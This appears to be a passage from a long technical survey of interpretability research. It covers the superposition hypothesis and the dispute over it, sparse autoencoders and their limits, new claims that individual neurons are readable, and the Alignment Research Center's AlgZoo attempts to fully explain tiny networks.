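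They compare this theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect theory and interpretability to help each other. Interpretability research usually assumes that features are directions in activation space, that a mechanism is located in identifiable components, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. With a theory, researchers could state these assumptions exactly and derive when they hold. A theory could also explain how a mechanism forms during training, as the theorem on group representations begins to do. Interpretability research gives theorists phenomena to explain, such as the waves in modular addition networks.

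Simon and colleagues answer several objections, including that decades of work have not produced a theory and that language models are too complicated for one. The objection that matters most for belief states is that the missing theory is a theory of data. Shai and colleagues could predict a fractal because they had written the process that generated the training data. Levinson had no such process for Gemma and so could not predict which shapes it should contain. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of data is also necessary and is part of their project. But they list it among the open problems, so their reply is closer to accepting the objection than to answering it.

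Because the process generating the data was known, computational mechanics could specify which probabilities the Mess3 network would have to distinguish. Shai and colleagues still needed an experiment to find out that training stores those probabilities linearly.

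## Superposition: a theory of features and the dispute over it

A theory of networks trained on photographs or ordinary text can assume much less about the data than computational mechanics could for Mess3. The superposition hypothesis assumes that the world contains far more features than a network has neurons, and that only a few of them are present at once. It predicts that the network will store the features in overlapping directions. For several years, much interpretability research was aimed at undoing that overlap. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had introduced the idea argued that he and his colleagues had misread their original evidence.

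### Cats, cars and dogs

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many of its neurons responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle, but others responded to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the description of the most famous example, "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

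Polysemantic neurons make experiments harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the picture might contain either when it fires. Ablating the neuron could damage the recognition of both, and a large weight from it to a later neuron could be part of the circuit for either.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show where such neurons come from. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a group of neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. The paper explained this as a way to save space. Cars and dogs don't often appear in the same spot, so the network could store both in the same neurons, and later neurons could recover the car from the combination. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron represented only one.

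### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, Olah among them, built a toy model to find out when a network would store features this way. Its input *x* is a list of features, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The model compresses this list into a shorter one, *h*, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature in *h*. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight *I* for how important each feature is:

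$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With five features and two numbers in *h*, the result depended on how often the features were present. When they were always present, the model represented the two most important features in a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

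An idealised pentagon shows how five features can fit. Number them in order around the pentagon, give each direction a squared length of 1.447, and set every constant in *b* to −0.447. The model then rebuilds the list as follows:

| Features present at full strength | Rebuilt strengths of features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

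The model reconstructs a single feature perfectly, because the negative constant cancels the small overlap with its neighbours. When two neighbouring features are active together, it reconstructs both too strongly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both vanish and feature 2, which was absent, appears instead.

How often this happens depends on how sparse the features are. If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present together in 8% of inputs, and the mistakes are rare enough to tolerate. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more are present together in 81%, and the model does better by storing fewer features.

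Real networks have much more room than this. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle store an enormous number of sparse features with little overlap. The toy model also predicts that an experimenter would see single neurons respond to several features. If the two numbers in *h* were neurons and feature 1 pointed along the first, that neuron would respond to all five features and the other neuron to four.

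The reverse inference, from polysemantic neurons to superposition, is weaker. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways for a neuron to become polysemantic. The simplest can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. In a space of two neurons, two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to each neuron's axis, as in the example of sums and differences from the Alpaca study. Each neuron then responds to both features, though the features don't overlap. The other two ways are that the network stores features nonlinearly, or that its representations combine parts without having separate features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore more direct evidence that neurons are the wrong units, or that an experimenter has misdescribed what the neuron detects, than it is of superposition.

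### Undoing the overlap

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, an algorithm might be able to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. For an activation vector *x*, it computes a long list of feature strengths *f* and uses them to rebuild *x*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

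The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the use of features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Each column of *W<sub>d</sub>* is one learned direction. The experimenter chooses the number of directions and sets λ, which controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. This design takes from the theory only the claims that features are directions, that they add up, and that few are active at once.

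In 2023, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They gave the autoencoder more features than the layer had neurons, then had a person rate samples of features and neurons on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12. Some features responded to specific things, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

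That result set the direction of the field. Within a year, Anthropic had trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Researchers devised new penalties and benchmarks, and built circuits from learned features instead of neurons. Nearly all of this work assumed that the network's own units were unreadable.

### What the autoencoders left out

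A sparse autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations exactly, and the error matters more than the usual scores suggest. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring the error by how much training computation it effectively cancels. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. This result was for one autoencoder at one layer, but a study of circuits needs several autoencoders.

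Papers had mostly reported the percentage of loss recovered, which makes autoencoders look better. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, deleting the layer's output raises it to 10.0, and substituting the autoencoder's version raises it to 3.35. The autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss, but mainly because deleting a layer does so much damage. Equal increases in loss are also not equally serious. As Bushnaq points out, going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

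The learned features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the features recurred across runs. If features are supposed to be things the network itself uses, a second analysis of the same network should find them again. The features also change with the autoencoder's size, since larger autoencoders tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones.

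*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are random. The title refers to a dead salmon in a brain scanner that appeared, under standard statistics, to respond to human emotions. The usual automated scores for features can be about as high for a random transformer as for a trained one. One possible reason is that text consists of many sparse features, and random weights preserve enough of them for an autoencoder to find. The autoencoder's features would then be real, but they would describe the data rather than anything the network had learned. Some features of trained models clearly depend on learning, but an experimenter can't identify them from an average score.

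In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used the method to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would generalise better than one that could use any chance pattern in its training data, but it mostly did not. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Probes on small sets of autoencoder features fitted the training data but did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The result contributed to the team's change of research strategy.

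Unlike a probe, however, the autoencoder can reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Levinson used one this way to find groups of features in Gemma that might represent beliefs. Sparse features also make weights easier to read in some networks. The method is therefore a good source of hypotheses, provided that somebody tests them on the original network.

### The return to neurons

All the comparisons above assume that individual neurons are a poor alternative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. They then built a method for tracing circuits directly in the neurons.

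Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) went much further. It argues, as what he calls a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation of InceptionV1 from the start. He writes that the circuit with the car and dog neurons was the only one of its kind that he and Olah showed, and the only one he ever saw. He knows of no other published example. In his new reading, no later neuron recovers the car from the combination.

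*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a press account by 高 (2026), describes the essay's reinterpretations in some detail. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, car fronts and the spray from a fireboat activate it, and round things push its activation the other way. The supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera with its two sides symmetrical. A car seen from the front therefore activates them, and the signal continues to the car detectors.

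Cammarata blames the original mistake partly on the tools. Researchers in 2020 used an algorithm to generate the image that most excited a neuron. InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, and according to 高, the algorithm tended to fill its images with fur and whiskers even when the neuron responded to something else. The new procedure keeps the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron. Researchers also use it to examine what suppresses the neuron most.

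One can always find some property that cats and cars share, so an explanation of this kind needs to make predictions. The V-shape reading predicts which new images should excite the neuron and which should suppress it. Flames and fireboats are good examples, since nobody would have guessed them from "cats and cars".

### Retraining the vision model

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and a better description of one neuron doesn't change that. Cammarata attributes the problem to flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

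This result is strong evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share them, because a network of the same size would have the same shortage.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts instead of unrelated ones, so that a single car neuron replaced many neurons for particular kinds of car. He also describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer containing many curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. One of the ten replaced about ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two handled various kinds of circle. All ten were interpretable.

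Curves may be an easy case, though, because a network that runs short of neurons for them can use an obvious broader category, "curves at any angle". A language model has to store facts about Danish tax law and volleyball, and it is less clear what broader category would cover both.

### How a neuron might grow

In place of superposition, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each close to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives a longer illustration, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

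Someone who saw only the neuron's responses to flowers and broccoli would call it polysemantic, while someone who had watched its responses develop could explain every step. But a long enough chain of small steps can connect anything to anything, and ablating this neuron will still affect how the network processes both dogs and broccoli. The account is more informative as a claim about training, because saved versions of the network can show whether each new response started next to an old one.

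For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In recent transformers, a neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the residual stream *x*:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

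SiLU is similar to ReLU but smooth, so the first factor works roughly as a gate that is open or nearly shut. The second factor can be positive or negative. Since *a* multiplies the neuron's output vector *w*, an open gate can add either a positive or a negative multiple of *w* to the residual stream, and the two may have different functions.

He acknowledges that the 90% figure is uncertain. It comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a Titanic neuron activates strongly on text about the ship and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. When he examined small samples more closely and looked only at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He considered leaving out the overall score, but early readers wanted a number. An imperfect tool can also make a neuron look less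 coherent than it is. One tool that used only the preceding text gave the Titanic neuron "unrelated jobs" that often turned out to be predicting the word "boat".

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons highly relevant to one concept consistently responded to others, but at different strengths, with little overlap between the ranges. A researcher who sets the threshold high enough to include only the top range will therefore see one concept and miss the others.

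### Testing descriptions of neurons

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses separate measurements instead of a general impression of cleanness. Its authors, including Cammarata, all work at the company Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

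They first removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly answers the complaint about thresholds, because it gives a reason to care most about strong activations.

Tigges and colleagues next examined what each neuron does in context. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases that work alike into modes. Two passages about different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. The exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

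Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and Tigges and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model that had read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. Where activations were high, putting the guesses in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
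- A model used the description to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first of these is the least demanding, since most random text has nothing to do with Colorado. Passages about Utah would make a better comparison. The second is more informative because it measures how much the description helps the network, and so is the third, because a vague description would give little help in beating 10 billion tokens. The study includes random directions as a baseline because good scores for neurons don't show that neurons are special. If arbitrary mixtures of neurons had equally tidy roles, the tidiness would come from the data or the method.

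### Neurons per token

The deletion result covers one model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated it on 23. Each model could lose as many neurons as it liked on each token, provided that its loss rose by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
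| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The critique also questions the original figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left intact a shared expert that every token passes through. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model, and the promised test of the 90% estimate hasn't been done yet.

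Even if all 286,000 neurons are perfectly readable, nobody can read that many to explain one token. The result therefore limits what readable neurons are useful for, but it doesn't show that neurons are polysemantic.

### Replies from sceptics

Other researchers doubted that the essay changed much. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several responses reported in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too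 far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because someone could know one main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how a model plans a proof. Similarly, Jonas and Kording could describe every transistor in a microprocessor without explaining how it ran Donkey Kong.

A more specific defence of superposition is that Cammarata looked for it in the wrong place. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that networks at or near full capacity use something like it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs much more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. The 2022 toy model is consistent with this division, since its compressed layer stores features but does no computation on them.

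Researchers have found it harder to show that networks compute with more features than neurons. One toy model appeared to calculate 100 separate functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs into the training targets, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In support of superposition, researchers have reported neurons in language models that respond to many unrelated phrases. Cammarata's rereading of InceptionV1 doesn't by itself explain those neurons.

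The best evidence for overlap in the residual stream comes from Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which examines a one-layer transformer through 4,096 learned features. These features share a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and some features must affect others by accident. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN", as in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, to the output promotes "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect.

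The researchers calculated how much each connection affects the output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Much of what a reader of the weights would see is therefore noise that has little effect on the loss. Still, the researchers estimate that the helpful connections outnumber the transformer's parameters, as one would expect if many circuits were packed into few weights.

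Neurons could therefore be readable even if the connections between them are not. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this difficulty by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. Judged only by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as a neuron that fires for both cats and cars.

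They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as the older view held, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with the autoencoders.

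Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the assumption, shared by superposition and sparse autoencoders, that a direction represents one feature and the length along it represents that feature's strength. He trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different lengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when summed, steer toward an unrelated one. These results show that labeling a direction isn't enough to predict what the network will do with it, but because he deliberately searched for these vectors, they don't show that the model normally stores anything this way.

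### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Both sides accept that a neuron can respond to several things, but they disagree about which things the same neuron will respond to. If concepts share a neuron to save space, the best ones to combine are those that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related, and a network retrained from a different random start should often combine them differently. If a neuron comes to respond to more things by generalizing, those things should resemble each other or appear in the same contexts, like the dogs in the flower field.

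An experimenter could train one language model design at several widths, from several random starts, saving versions throughout training. They could then list the concepts behind each neuron's strongest activations and test whether pairs of concepts that share a neuron are more closely related than random pairs of equally common concepts. They would have to choose the measure of relatedness before looking at the results. Co-occurrence alone isn't enough, because two kinds of car are obviously related but seldom appear in the same photograph. Superposition predicts more unrelated pairs as the network gets narrower, while Cammarata's account predicts broader neurons.

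The test would be sharper if the experimenter planted two invented subjects in the training text, with no vocabulary or context in common, so that no chain of small steps leads from one to the other. If narrow networks still put both in the same neurons, and later neurons can tell them apart by reading the combination, that is superposition. If the networks instead lose one of the subjects or blur its details, that supports the generalization account. Cammarata's layer of ten neurons is the closest experiment so far, but it had no planted subjects and a person judged the results.

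### Agents that run the experiments

An experiment like this would have been extremely laborious a few years ago, because people would have had to interpret hundreds of thousands of neurons several times. In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which one language model read the passages that most activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. Another model used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the project scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. By the most generous measure, the project could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. A later system of this kind described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its descriptions scored slightly higher than human ones on an automated measure (0.61 against 0.55).

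Agents can run experiments on a neuron as well as describe it, as in the work that Tigges and colleagues report. According to 高, Cammarata's team also used agents to trace and ablate the circuit with the supposed dog neurons. An agent can do this for thousands of uninteresting neurons, whereas a person might do it for a few interesting ones. This matters for claims about what most neurons are like.

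This makes it easier to test a hypothesis about a neuron, but someone still has to decide what the hypothesis should be about. The automated description of the John neuron doesn't mention John, because the system that wrote it looked only at what makes neurons fire. More computing power would only have produced a more careful description of what makes the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap did better because they started from the idea that a neuron is a vector that the network adds in certain contexts.

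When tests are easy to run, false positives also multiply, which was the problem with the salmon. If a worthless description passes a check 1% of the time, and agents try one on each of those 458,752 neurons, more than 4,500 will pass. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. Agents can run those comparisons too, using random directions, untrained networks or shuffled descriptions. But the alternatives have to come from a theory, and superposition currently provides much more exact ones than recursive generalization does. The toy model has a formula for when two features should share a direction, while Cammarata's account doesn't yet predict how far a neuron should grow or when it should stop.

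## AlgZoo: attempts to explain very small networks fully

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, judges an explanation of a network by how well it predicts how often the network gets its task right. In January 2026, during a debate about how much understanding the field should aim for, it released a set of tiny trained networks for other researchers to try. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into one with 432 and failed. (GPT-2 small has 124 million.)

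### Estimating accuracy without samples

The usual way to measure accuracy is to run the network on random inputs and count the right answers. This gives a good figure but doesn't explain it. The centre wants a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure deduced from the network's structure. Such an estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses between ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before anyone has looked at the weights.

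Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) gives an example of the difference. Suppose a rough analysis of a function on *n*-bit inputs suggests that its output averages 0, but someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. The sampling estimate of the average is then 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, or almost 0, because nothing in the known structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest. The mechanistic estimate can rise to 1 only if someone explains the pattern.

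The centre judges these estimates in two ways. The first is the mean squared error for a given amount of computation, with sampling as the competitor. If a network's accuracy is *p*, the expected squared error from *N* random inputs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate, so testing it on 10,000 random inputs would typically estimate that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. This would take roughly 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. This is the performance to match. One estimate might be close by luck, so the test averages over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to its weights or by retraining it from other random starts.

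The second measure, surprise accounting, counts bits. One bit is the surprise of calling a coin toss correctly. The total is

$$\text{surprise of the explanation's own checks} + \text{surprise left in the accuracy}$$

Checking the sign of a weight counts as one bit if either sign was equally likely. Finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2<sup>11</sup>. The centre calls an explanation a full understanding if the total for all its checks is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. That number can't exceed the number of bits in the weights, so an explanation whose checks total more bits than the weights contain is too long.

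### Two numbers, ten parameters

The centre has spent most of its time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The hidden neurons *h* start at zero and change with each new number *x*:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h\,h_{\text{old}} + W_i\,x)$$

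After the last number, a third matrix turns *h* into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The smallest of these networks has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so its matrices have 4, 2 and 4 entries. Its task is to locate the smaller number, which is the second-largest of the two.

Rescaling the neurons leaves the output unchanged, so the researchers could set the input weights to +1 and −1. The recurrent weights then have the form

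$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix}-a & b\\ c & -d\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0 < a, d \le 1 \le b, c$$

The first neuron raises the score of the first position and lowers the score of the second, and the second neuron does the opposite.

In a hand-built version, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are all exactly 1. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step. After the second step, they hold ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The first position gets the higher score, which is right because 3 is smaller. For any two numbers, one neuron ends up holding the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the other holds the reverse, so this version is always right.

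In the trained network the four weights are not exactly 1. Call the two numbers *u* and *v*, and let *P* and *Q* be positive constants that depend on the output weights. There are six cases:

| Input | Active neurons at the end | Score of second position minus score of first |
|---|---|---|
| *u* > 0, *v* < *au* | second | *Q*(*cu* − *v*) |
| *u* > 0, *au* < *v* < *cu* | both | (*Qc* + *Pa*)*u* − (*P* + *Q*)*v* |
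| *u* > 0, *v* > *cu* | first | *P*(*au* − *v*) |
| *u* < 0, *v* > *du* | first | *P*(*bu* − *v*) |
| *u* < 0, *bu* < *v* < *du* | both | (*Qd* + *Pb*)*u* − (*P* + *Q*)*v* |
| *u* < 0, *v* < *bu* | second | *Q*(*du* − *v*) |

The network is right if the last column is positive when *u* is larger and negative when *v* is larger. It is always right when only one neuron is active. In the first row, for example, *v* is less than *au*, which is at most *cu*, so the difference is positive, and *u* is the larger number. Mistakes can happen only in the two cases where both neurons are active. On a graph of *u* against *v*, these cases are wedges around the line *u* = *v*. The network's answer changes along a line that would match *u* = *v* exactly if the two coefficients were equal, and in the trained network they agree to within about one part in 2,048.

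The error rate follows from geometry. A line with slope 1 + 1/2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian with a line of slope 1, and the network is wrong for inputs that fall between them. The two wedges together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is

$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

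The measured rate is very close to this. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The Alignment Research Center counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four cases with one active neuron.
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the two wedges, at 11 bits each.

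The total is 40 bits. The rescaling and the algebra work for any weights, so they add no bits, and the estimate is so close that almost no surprise remains. (The 4 bits look unnecessary, because the larger coefficient in the table depends only on whether *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* is above 1, which the first item already covers.) Training probably had to bring the coefficients in the wedges together, so the centre thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, and it counts this as a full understanding.

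### Three numbers, 32 parameters

The next network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers could still have checked each region, but they would not have accepted that as an explanation. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and each region adds computing time and bits of surprise. For a deep enough network, the checks would require far more bits than the weights contain.

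They therefore looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several. They produced two estimates of the accuracy that rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. The centre thinks it more or less fully understands this case too, but is less sure. The analysis also led to a hand-built network of this kind that is 99.99% accurate.

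### Ten numbers, 432 parameters

The network that the centre could not fully explain has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers. Each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, and these 160 on-or-off states have far too many combinations to examine. The researchers then used the more usual method of looking for meaningful features, and found some by reading the weights.

Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Rounding their weights to whole numbers gives

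$$n_2' = n_2 + n_4, \qquad n_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - (n_2 + n_4)\big)$$

where a prime marks the value after reading *x*. Write *m* for the sum of the two neurons. Adding the equations gives

$$m' = m + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - m) = \max(m, x)$$

The sum is therefore the largest number so far (or zero, if every number was negative). Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number raised it.

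Three more neurons build on these two:

$$n_7' = \mathrm{ReLU}(m - x), \quad n_6' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x), \quad n_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + n_6 - n_7 - x)$$

Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the latest, because *n*<sub>2</sub> is one step out of date. Neuron 1 leaves out the number two before the latest. With the sequence 2, 5, 3, 4 they behave like this:

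| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the end, neuron 7 is 1, so the largest number is 4 + 1 = 5. Neuron 1, which leaves out the 5, is 0, so the largest of the other numbers, and therefore the second-largest in the sequence, is 4.

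Based on this, the researchers built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, which computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It is 99% accurate, so the idea works for the task. But it doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons and makes nearly five times as many mistakes. The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. The five neurons above have unusually few strong connections, while most of the other 11 are densely connected. Even for the five, the whole-number weights are approximations, and nobody has worked out how the rounding errors accumulate. Above all, none of this gives a way to calculate the trained network's accuracy of 95.3%.

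This would be a respectable partial result by the standards of most circuit studies, because it includes a plausible algorithm and several neurons whose roles follow from their weights. The centre would consider even matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, though it regards that as easier than fully understanding the network.

### What readers found by experiment

Several readers then tried to explain the 432-parameter network, mostly by measuring its activations. One found that four of the neurons could be described well by a linear function of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared.

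Another reader set every input except the two largest to zero, and the accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes depend on the other eight numbers. Ablating almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy. This reader also found that the hidden state traces a spiral over the steps, and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest, and it helps the network avoid giving the position of the largest.

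Someone replied to ask whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, and pointed out that the correlations would have to be derived from the weights instead of observed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center, states the rule behind this request. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic argument may not assume that they are correlated in general. The rule comes from a worry that larger models, which training optimises to look good on the inputs people check, could behave differently on rare ones. Nobody suspects a network that ranks ten numbers of doing this, so here the rule is mainly practice for harder cases.

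The second reader then worked out which neurons stay active after a large number arrives. Once that pattern is fixed, the rest of the computation is a single linear map for each pair of positions. When the largest number came first, three directions accounted for 94–98% of the variance in the output scores. This analysis is closer to what the centre wants because the maps come from the weights. To get an accuracy from them, one would still have to deduce how often each pattern of active neurons occurs.

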